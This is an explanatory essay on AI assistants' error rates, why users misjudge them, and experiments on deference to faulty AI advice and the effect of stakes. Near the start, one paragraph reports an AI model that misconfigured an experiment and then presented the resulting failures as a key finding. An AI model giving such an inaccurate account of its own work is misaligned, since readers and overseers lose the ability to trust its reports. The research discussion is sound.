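Other tests of professional work also set a high standard. The data company Surge AI gave models 50 tax assignments and counted an attempt as a pass only if it met at least 95% of the requirements. The strongest model passed 10.8% of the time. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how often human judges find an AI's work on a freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026.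 In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Gains this large are a reason to update estimates often, but even the newest model's work fell short of the professional's on most projects.

Tasks that look alike can have very different error rates, even within one office. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When they asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to work from, it included too much information to communicate clearly. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgement.

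Some of the failures would have been hard for a reader to notice. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a person who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

### Why users misjudge the odds

Experiments support Passi and colleagues' observation that users treat fluency and length as signs of accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. People tended to overestimate accuracy when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

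The researchers compared people's confidence in the models' answers with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its answer. They measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence and the model's. They also measured the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

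Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns a probability of 90% to 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 are right. A reader thinks each answer is 80% likely to be right, though only 65 of the 100 are. The model's average confidence is 65%, so her calibration gap is 15 points. She could close the gap by lowering her estimate to 65% for every answer, but she still wouldn't know which ones to check. If she could see the model's confidence in each answer, she could check only the less certain half and cover 30 of the 35 errors.

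When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their usual wording did not convey.

People also misjudge an assistant because they reason about it as they would about a person. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on this habit. It is reasonable to assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also writes good sentences. The same inference can fail for a language model, whose strengths don't go together as a person's do. An analyst who sees an assistant solve a hard statistical problem may assume it can also copy a figure from a table correctly.

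*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, shows how this unevenness can affect professionals' work. In its experiment, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. Some consultants had to develop an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to marketing. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps on average and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher.

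The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong answer, and they needed to combine its data with details from interview notes to find the right one. Of those without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview. Lijo's comparison of time saved and errors made uses these figures. The graders gave higher ratings to the written recommendations of consultants who used AI, even when the answers were wrong.

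The researchers chose the brand task because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the result doesn't show how often AI harms consulting work. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models. The study is still relevant because both tasks were normal work for a consultant, and nothing about them indicated that GPT-4 would help participants with one and mislead them on the other.

Mollick, who worked on the 2023 experiment, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness is no longer mainly about simple errors or hallucinations. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Neither Mollick nor the other AI systems he used as checkers found major factual errors. But the first version was dull, and when he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations without considering what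 Auden had said about the poem. It corrected such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it did not identify any of them on its own. A user who checks only for false facts would underestimate p for this kind of work.

Experience corrects these estimates less than one might expect, because users rarely learn about errors they don't check for. Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 20 of 200 memos, and the analyst learns about only four of those errors. She will estimate p at 2%, when it is 10%. Checking only the memos that look suspicious wouldn't fix this, because she would learn little about errors in the ones that look fine.

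### Three experiments with a faulty assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond when they cannot tell in advance whether an assistant is right. They report three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, including a small online repeat of the first. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

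The survey included a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation, so about half of its answers were wrong. It behaved normally on any other subject.

In Study 1, 121 people in a laboratory worked without the assistant and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

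Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Participants who happened to get more faulty puzzles were not measurably less confident than the rest. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they could not learn from the errors they had accepted.

People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow them. People who said they enjoyed demanding thinking opened the chat less often, but were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers once they opened it. These are correlations, because the experiment did not try to change anyone's trust or habits.

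Study 2 added time pressure. All 485 participants had the assistant except on one randomly placed puzzle, which served as a baseline. About half had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the baseline puzzle and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with the assistant. The limit didn't make people turn to the assistant more often. They followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the time limit and 74.6% without the limit.

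People followed 80.3% of the assistant's correct answers without a time limit and 67.4% with one, though part of this drop may be due to people running out of time, which counted as an error. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that hurrying made people worse at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Under time pressure, participants who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

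In Study 3, 238 of 450 online participants earned $0.20 and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the payment nor the feedback. Payment and feedback together raised the rate at which people overrode the AI's wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also raised the rate at which people followed its correct answers from 87.6% to 92.2%, so participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

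| Puzzles solved | No assistant | Assistant correct | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Study 3 always combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them worked. Payment gives people a reason to think harder. Feedback also shows them that the assistant is often wrong, so a participant who followed the assistant on the first few puzzles could soon raise her estimate of p. The lesson would be to tell people about errors if feedback caused most of the effect, but it would concern what they stand to lose if payment did.

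The table also shows that even attentive people did worse with a wrong answer than with no assistant. With payment and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles without the assistant and 45.5% when it was wrong, a difference of 18.7 points. In the group with neither, the difference was 11.7 points. These differences are rough because the baselines come from one puzzle per person, but they give no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from a wrong answer relative to having no assistant.

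### Surrender or reasonable deference

Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They count a trial as surrender if the participant opened the chat, received a wrong answer and gave that answer. Across all the studies, participants surrendered on 73.2% of the trials in which they consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They overrode it and solved the puzzle on 19.7% of these trials, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%.

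The 73.2% overstates the assistant's influence. The wrong answer it gave was the one people are already tempted to give, and participants in Study 1 got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong without help. The experiments didn't record a first answer before people opened the chat, so a participant who would have said 10 cents on her own also counts as having surrendered.

The comparison with the group that had no assistant gives a rough estimate of the assistant's actual influence. Wrong answers from the assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points, on the puzzles where people opened the chat. So when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, it turned a right answer into a wrong one about 27 times in 100, rather than the 80 that the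 follow rate might suggest. The same calculation for correct answers gives a gain of about 46 points.

Follow rates also don't show how much thought people gave the answer. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the number. Shaw and Nave interpret the rates as a sign of minimal scrutiny, which is plausible for many participants, but they didn't observe scrutiny directly.

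Following the assistant may also have been a good decision. By Fok and Weld's standard, deferring is appropriate when a person can expect the AI to do better than she would. People solved fewer than half of these puzzles alone, and they had no reason to suspect that the assistant was designed to fail half the time. Based on the Study 1 figures, access to the assistant would have raised average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time and people followed it at the same rates. Even though the assistant was right only half the time, participants who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. The participants in Studies 1 and 2 also had little to lose from a wrong answer, so even a short check may not have been worth the effort to them.

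Shaw and Nave accept part of this objection, writing that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments isolate the effect under controlled conditions and are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

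Some of the results are worrying even if deferring was reasonable. These puzzles are easy to check once a person has an answer. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. Yet in Study 1 people followed wrong answers almost as often as right ones. In Study 3, people given payment and feedback overrode twice as many wrong answers, which shows that many could have done better.

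For ordinary use, the difference between the two follow rates is more informative than the number of errors people accepted. In Study 1, the assistant was wrong on about half of the puzzles, so about 40 in every 100 consultations ended with the participant accepting a wrong answer. If people followed wrong answers at the same rate with an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time, the figure would be four in 100. The number of errors a user accepts would then depend mostly on the assistant's reliability, because she filters out few of them herself. She learns little about p from finding an answer convincing.

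### Estimating p from checked samples

A better way to estimate p is to count errors in a sample of outputs that somebody has checked properly. The sample should come from the same assistant and the same kind of task as the output in question. For the analyst, that might mean two-page memos based on market studies. The user should decide beforehand what counts as a serious error, or she may be tempted to excuse the ones she finds.

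She should choose the sample at random, or check every output for a while. For a few outputs, she could do the task herself before looking at the assistant's version. Shaw similarly advises people who want to protect their own skills to form an answer first and then use AI to challenge it. Answering first also helps her estimate p, because a fluent draft can't influence a conclusion she has already written down.

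Suppose the analyst has checked her last 50 client memos and found three serious errors. She catches only about 60% of such errors, so the true number is probably closer to five (3 / 0.6). Her estimate of p is therefore 5/50, or 10%, twice the figure she had assumed.

With only fifty memos in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 25%. But she doesn't need a precise figure. Checking a client memo is worthwhile if p is above 1.33%, and checking an internal memo only if p is above 33%. The whole range lies between these thresholds, so she should keep checking client memos and can accept internal ones, provided she produces both in the same way from similar sources. The estimate took her only the extra time to write down what she found, because she was already checking the client memos.

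The analyst should count errors separately for each kind of task. An assistant that summarises arguments well may still copy figures badly, and an average over both would make the figures look more reliable than they are. With one count for figures and another for the rest of the text, she may find that she only needs to check the figures. When the provider replaces the model, she should start new counts and treat the old ones as a rough guide.

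A new user has no record to draw on, so she can begin with a published test, if one resembles her work and defines failure similarly, and then check her first outputs in full. Ten outputs without a failure would show only that p is probably below about 26%. That may be enough for notes only she will read, but not for much else. Until she has more evidence, she is safer assuming that p is somewhat higher than it seems, because Lijo's example suggests that underestimating p does more harm than overestimating it.

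Her own doubts are still somewhat useful. In Study 3, when people were 10 points more confident in an answer, the odds that it was right were 22% higher, which would raise an even chance to about 55%. If she has time to check only some of the outputs, she can start with the ones she doubts. But she should estimate p only from outputs she picked at random.

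## Judging the stakes, and what people do when they are raised

A user who has estimated p still has to judge L, the loss if nobody finds an error. Most people do this informally. When researchers ask people why they check AI output or leave it alone, people mention who will read it, how much they trust the tool and how much time they have. In some experiments, people accepted fewer of the assistant's errors when money depended on the answer, but in one they accepted more.

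### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. The researchers work at Google and at the research institute of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public service advertising. They asked an open-ended question about whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% described always checking.

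The reasons people gave match the quantities in the checking rule. Some reasons concerned L, the loss from a mistake. Some people checked when the topic was important or work-related, or because a mistake would make them look stupid, while others saw no need because they used AI only for entertainment. Other reasons concerned p, the chance of a mistake. Many people checked because they had seen AI make mistakes, while others had stopped checking because it had served them well for a long time. For some people, c, the effort of checking, was too high because they used AI to be quick and checking was an extra step.

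About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who do this may miss errors that are hard to spot.

It is also unclear what people meant by checking. A quarter of the answers described comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine or a website. Other people read the text for relevance, grammar or tone, which would rarely expose a wrong figure. People count towards the 75% whether they glance over the output or open every source.

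More warnings would probably not change much. In the same survey, 70% of people already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers showed them sample notices and asked them to mark helpful and unhelpful words. People disliked general statements that AI can make mistakes and preferred direct advice such as "Double-check for accuracy!" Some wanted to know how to do that, and one complained that having to check seemed to defeat the purpose of AI.

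People also set different standards for AI at work and in private life. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed 300 people in four English-speaking countries in September 2024. Of the 170 who answered both questions about accuracy, 24.1% called it "extremely important" in AI tools for work and 8.8% in tools for private life. Including those who answered "very important" raises the shares to 67.0% and 32.9%. Twenty-nine people gave the top answer for work only, and three gave it for private life only. The survey did not define "accuracy", so some people may have been thinking of flawless output and others of output that was good enough to use.

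Whether a task is for work or private life is only a rough guide to its stakes. A wrong dose of medicine at home can do far more harm than a wrong line in the minutes of a meeting. Someone who always checks AI output less strictly outside work will skip some of the most important checks.

The type of task also matters. In interviews for Bo Hyun Hong's *When AI Output Becomes “Good Enough”*, university students often accepted serviceable answers for quick summaries and coding, but were more likely to question and verify output for research and complex writing.

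### Confidence, effort and time at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 real examples of generative AI use from 319 people who used it at work at least once a week. People reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Critical thinking included setting a goal and refining the request as well as checking the output, so the share of examples in which people checked the output was probably lower.

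Of the 319 people, 116 gave avoiding a bad outcome as a reason for thinking critically. One pharmacist used ChatGPT to help write documents for a professional review and double-checked them because a mistake might lead to suspension. However, 55 people saw no need to think critically about a task they considered trivial.

Other obstacles had nothing to do with the stakes. Lack of time held back 44 people, and 58 had trouble inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. In terms of the checking rule, this second group had a low catch rate, and a higher L would not have raised it. A sales representative said that missing a daily quota could mean losing the job, which left little time to think about what the AI wrote. This person had a great deal at stake, but it depended on speed, so time spent checking put the job at greater risk.

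Confidence also predicted critical thinking. People rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task on a five-point scale. In Lee and colleagues' regression results, each extra point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with odds about 30% higher. These correlations come from a single survey and don't show that confidence in the AI caused people to think less. If it does, a user who overrates the assistant both underestimates p and pays less attention.

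In 55% of the examples where people rated the effort of evaluating and quality-checking, they felt it took less effort with AI than without. In only 16% did they feel it took more. Lee and colleagues say this could mean that the AI helped people evaluate the work or that people evaluated it less thoroughly, but questionnaire answers cannot distinguish between the two.

They also object to saving critical thinking for high-stakes work, because people who never practise on ordinary tasks may lose the ability they need when something serious comes up. The survey did not follow anyone's skills over time, so this argument rests on earlier research into automation. Even so, the checking rule leaves out this possible loss of skill. Checking the internal memo costs the analyst an average of $34 more than it saves, so checking it regularly would make sense only if the practice were worth that much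 to her. She can get some practice for less money, since she needs to check a random sample of memos anyway to estimate p.

All these surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Someone who accepts a wrong figure without thinking about it has no decision to report. People may also exaggerate how much they check because checking sounds responsible. Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking before asking about their own, which may have helped them recall more instances. Researchers have to vary the stakes and observe what people do to find out whether they check more when more depends on the answer.

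### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who can neither trust nor check an answer can still decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people are still willing to do so when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of these questions wrong.

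The first two experiments offered no money for right answers. In one, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with access to it. In the other, they declined 44% and 3%.

The next three experiments added stakes for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 3 had 843 participants, and those playing for money saw a reminder of these payments with every question. The table's figures for wrong answers were calculated by subtracting the other two columns from the total.

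| Study 3 | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| AI available, no stakes | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| No AI, stakes | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| AI available, stakes | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether or not money was at stake. It also led people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. Participants with AI and no stakes seem to have copied almost every reply. They scored 10.5%, and someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11%, because two of the researchers' 18 stock replies named a colour that would count as right.

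Raising the stakes helped somewhat. People with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was involved, compared with 5.27 when it was not. Their share of wrong answers fell by 11.6 percentage points, about half because they answered "I don't know" more often and half because they got more questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would increase "I don't know" answers less when people had access to AI, but they found no clear sign of this. The increase was 9 points without AI and 6 points with it.

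Accuracy must have improved partly because participants rejected the advice more often, not only because they asked for it less. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, and higher stakes still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere. Among people without AI, higher stakes made no difference to accuracy in Studies 3 and 4, which suggests that few of them looked up answers for 10 cents.

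Even with money at stake, people still did poorly. Under the payment rule, the answers in the table would cost a participant about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with AI. Declining all six would have cost nothing.

People's confidence helps explain why they kept answering. With equal rewards and penalties, an answer is worth giving if it is more likely right than wrong. Only Study 2 measured participants' confidence. With stakes, it averaged 37.7 out of 100 without the AI and 73.5 with it. Someone who believes an answer has a 73.5% chance of being right expects to gain 4.7 cents by giving it. Answering was therefore reasonable for most participants with AI given their estimate of p, but that estimate was badly wrong, and raising the stakes did not correct it. The AI had an even larger effect on confidence without stakes, when the average was 29.6 without the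 AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot be explained as sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. It is reasonable to expect an AI system to know what colour a well-known film team wears. When the researchers gave the questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments show that people could not tell when this advice was bad and that having it made them much more confident, but not that they were careless, given what they had reason to believe.

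### An experiment in which higher stakes did not help

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, gave people a task closer to medical diagnosis. Participants looked at X-rays of invented creatures built from blocks and decided whether each one had a made-up bone disease, which they could recognise by at least two symptoms. They diagnosed 40 X-rays alone and then the same 40 again, in a different order, with suggestions from an AI. The AI was right about 28 and wrong about 12.

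The experiment raised the stakes with both money and a story:

| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which the bonus ran out | 60% | 75% |
| The disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment |

Everyone received £4.50 in the end. Copying the AI throughout would have given 70% accuracy, which would have earned about £1 under the low-stakes terms, if the bonus shrank evenly, and nothing under the raised-stakes terms. People in the raised-stakes group therefore had a stronger financial reason to find the AI's mistakes. They had also had a chance to learn how often it was wrong from the practice set, where they could see the true diagnoses and the AI misdiagnosed 6 of the 20 X-rays.

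The high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses when they had the AI's suggestions, but they were no more accurate than the low-stakes group, and they gave the wrong diagnosis significantly more often when the AI was wrong. Johnson had predicted that they would be more accurate and make fewer of these errors.

The evidence for greater over-reliance is weaker than it looks, because Johnson's main measure includes mistakes that participants would have made without the AI. Relative self-reliance, which excludes those mistakes, had a median of 42% under low stakes and 33% under raised stakes, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .054). The AI was wrong about only 12 X-rays, so the nine-point gap amounts to at most about one X-ray per person.

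It is also doubtful that the two groups felt different stakes. In both groups, the median rating of the task's importance was the highest of the five options. The larger bonus also came with a harder target, so pressure to reach 90% may have affected people as much as the money did.

Johnson then examined how the time spent on an X-ray related to the result. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first diagnosis when the advice was wrong. According to the paper's summary, people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took. The estimates support a weaker claim. The two effects in the statistical model roughly cancel out, so extra time in the raised-stakes group was nearly unrelated to keeping a correct diagnosis.

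Johnson suggests that the X-rays were too complicated for participants to confirm their own judgement, and that under pressure they relied on the AI. The study had 52 participants, too few to establish that higher stakes generally increase over-reliance, but it gives a reason to doubt that raising the stakes reliably reduces it.

### When raising the stakes can help

More encouragingly, Shaw and Nave found that payment combined with feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong answers. The results may differ because higher stakes make people try harder, which helps only if they can find the right answer themselves or decline to answer.

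| Experiment | Could people find the answer themselves? | Could they decline? | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Often, and a wrong answer was easy to expose | Not offered as a choice | Far more overrides of wrong advice, with feedback also given |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | Seldom | Yes | Slightly more right answers and more "I don't know" |
| Johnson | Hard to confirm | No | More time, no gain in accuracy, some sign of more over-reliance |

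These results fit the idea that higher stakes help when effort can improve the answer. A person who doubts a puzzle answer can work through the sum, but effort won't tell her the colour of a turtle in a film she hasn't seen. Marcoccia and colleagues' results for unaided groups are also consistent with this, because higher stakes raised accuracy in only one of three experiments. The maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues fits too, since anyone with enough patience can trace a maze, and higher pay reduced the acceptance of wrong answers.

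A simple model explains why effort matters. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem herself. Let a be the chance that the AI is right, h the chance that she is right alone, e the cost of her effort, and S the difference in value between a right and a wrong result. Compared with being wrong for free, accepting is worth a × S on average and solving is worth h × S − e. She does better to accept when

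a ≥ h − e/S.

Suppose the analyst would get a question right 90% of the time with $40 of effort, and the assistant gets it right 80% of the time. If a right answer is worth $200 more than a wrong one, e/S is 0.2, and she should accept the assistant's answer because 0.8 is more than 0.9 − 0.2. If it is worth $5,000 more, e/S is only 0.008, and she should do the work herself.

Raising S shrinks the effort term towards zero but doesn't change a or h. It therefore removes deference that comes from saving effort, but not deference that comes from believing the AI is more accurate. If the analyst thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time, she will accept its answer however high the stakes are, even if the true figure is 60%.

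On the film questions, for example, participants were about twice as confident with the AI as without it, so higher stakes gave the typical participant little reason to override it. The puzzles differ because a quick check can show that an answer is wrong before the person has found the right one. This model leaves out that option. The feedback in the puzzle experiment would also have lowered people's estimate of a.

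Holstein and colleagues tested the effort side of the model with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, and chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. The researchers kept the maximum payout at £1.80 for everyone and varied what it rewarded:

- the ordinary scheme paid 6 pence for any right answer;
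- the flat bonus paid 3 pence for any right answer, and 3 pence more if the person had chosen to solve it;
- the targeted bonus paid 3 pence for any right answer, and 6 pence more for solving it, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

People accepted the AI's answer without attempting the image 50.5% of the time under the ordinary scheme, 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. A few pence made such a large difference that saving effort must have accounted for much of the original reliance. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%.

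Some of the drop in reliance was only apparent. With the flat bonus, people often chose to solve an image and then entered the same answer as the AI. In some cases they had presumably reached it themselves, but a few admitted that they copied it to get the extra money. The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images that people tend to classify better than the AI, where accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% under the ordinary scheme. The researchers report this gain as statistically significant after weighting the data, but it is only a quarter of a standard deviation, which would ordinarily be hard to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group.

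These results support part of the explanation. Incentives can make people do more of the work themselves, but this improves the outcome only where their own work is better than the AI's. The model does not explain why Johnson's participants relied more on wrong advice when the stakes were higher, since it predicts less reliance or no change. Pressure may have made them doubt themselves, or the finding may be due to chance, since the sample was small.

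Comparing separate experiments is also a weak test. The puzzle study added feedback to the payment, the film study let people lose money, and the X-ray study changed the target and the story along with the bonus. Any of these differences could have produced the pattern in the table. A proper test would vary both the stakes and the difficulty of checking in one experiment, which none of these studies did.

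Even so, the explanation suggests that it is useful for the analyst to ask whether she could recognise a wrong figure in the client memo if she looked for one. If she has the source table, the higher stakes justify spending more time checking. Without anything to compare the figure with, rereading the paragraph will mostly make it more familiar, and she would do better to find the source, ask somebody who knows the subject, or leave the figure out. The film experiments suggest that leaving it out, her equivalent of answering "I don't know", will be harder to consider once the assistant has supplied a number.

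### From ten cents to real losses

The amounts in these experiments were tiny. In the film study, a right answer paid 20 cents more than a wrong one. For someone who values her time at $12 an hour, that justifies at most a minute of checking, even if the check is certain to turn a wrong answer into a right one. By the checking rule, many participants were right to put little work into it. Their behaviour is weak evidence about a lawyer or an engineer who could spend a whole afternoon confirming one important claim.

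Larger losses also justify different kinds of checks. An employee worried about a $5,000 error can call a study's author, pay for a second opinion or postpone the decision, while participants in an online experiment have only a few minutes and a screen. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger or reputational stakes might make people behave more as they do without AI.

People may respond differently to reputational stakes than to financial ones. Much of what people feared in the surveys was embarrassment or trouble at work, but none of the stakes experiments threatened participants with either. Research on older forms of automation is somewhat encouraging. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on an automated aid and made fewer commission errors. Even so, serious consequences don't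 always make people careful, as when a lawyer cited fake cases from ChatGPT in court.

Real stakes may change people's behavior less than these bonuses did. Participants knew immediately what a wrong answer would cost them. Real losses may appear months later and fall on a client or a patient, and a person who never hears about them has little reason to change. High stakes at work also often come with a deadline, as the sales representative's quota did, and the time pressure can cancel the extra care.

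The assistants in the experiments were also unusually bad. Their advice was nearly always wrong in the film study, wrong about half the time in the puzzle study and wrong 30% of the time in the X-ray study. When an assistant is wrong only 5% of the time, a person who responds to higher stakes by rejecting more of its answers will mostly reject right ones. Suppose higher stakes led someone to override 20 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones. Over 1,000 answers, she would avoid 10 errors and reject about 48 right answers. That could still be worthwhile if she replaced the right answers with equally good ones of her own, but it would take a lot of work, and she might introduce more errors than she removed if she knew the subject poorly.

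Finally, the researchers always told participants what was at stake, in one case before every answer. Office workers are rarely told this. The analyst's summary looked the same on Friday as it had on Monday, and she had to realise for herself that a mistake in it would now do more harm.

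## Leaving faults for a later revision

People often accept a flawed draft because somebody will revise it before it matters. If a senior colleague reads every memo an analyst writes before it goes to a client, an error does harm only when the colleague misses it too.

Let r be the share of errors that this later reviewer catches. Without a reviewer, the analyst's $40 check of the client memo was worth $150, the average loss it prevented. With one, her check helps only with errors that the colleague would have missed, so it is worth

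(1 − r) × $150.

The check is worth $15 if the colleague catches 90% of errors, so the analyst should skip it, but it is worth $90 if the colleague catches only 40%, so she should do it. The break-even value of r, the share of errors the colleague catches, is 1 − 40/150, or about 0.73. The analyst herself finds 60%, so she can reasonably leave the checking to the colleague only if the colleague is better at finding errors than she is.

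The formula assumes an error costs nothing once the colleague catches it. In practice, the colleague returns the memo, the analyst has to reopen her sources, and a meeting may be delayed. If K is the extra cost of catching an error late, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × [(1 − r) × $5,000 + r × K]. Even with a colleague who catches 90% of errors, checking pays for itself once K exceeds about $926.

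### Two checks that miss the same errors

The calculation also assumes that the two checks are independent, so the colleague is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the analyst would find it. The table compares independent checks with checks that find exactly the same errors, assuming each person finds 60 of every 100 errors.

| | Independent checks | Identical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that both miss, per 100 | 16 | 40 |
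| Average loss left on the client memo | $40 | $100 |
| Value of the analyst's check | $60 | $0 |

Most pairs of readers fall somewhere between the two columns. If the analyst and her colleague both reread the memo for sense, they will both notice a garbled sentence and miss a plausible but wrong figure. They would do better to check for different things. For example, the analyst could compare the figures with the study while her colleague judges the argument.

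Here, r is the share of the errors found by the analyst's own check that her colleague would also catch. With the colleague's agreement, she can measure it by checking a series of memos and listing the errors, but passing on the drafts uncorrected. She then makes sure that every listed error is gone before release. If the colleague finds 9 of the 15 errors on her list, r is about 0.6. With so few errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, so she shouldn't stop checking yet.

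### Doctors who review drafted replies

Many American patients write to their doctors through online portals, and AI now drafts some of the replies for doctors to review and send. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending.

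Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one contained a mistyped medicine name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so r, the share they caught, was about one-third. If the analyst's colleague were no better at catching faults, her own check would still be worth $100.

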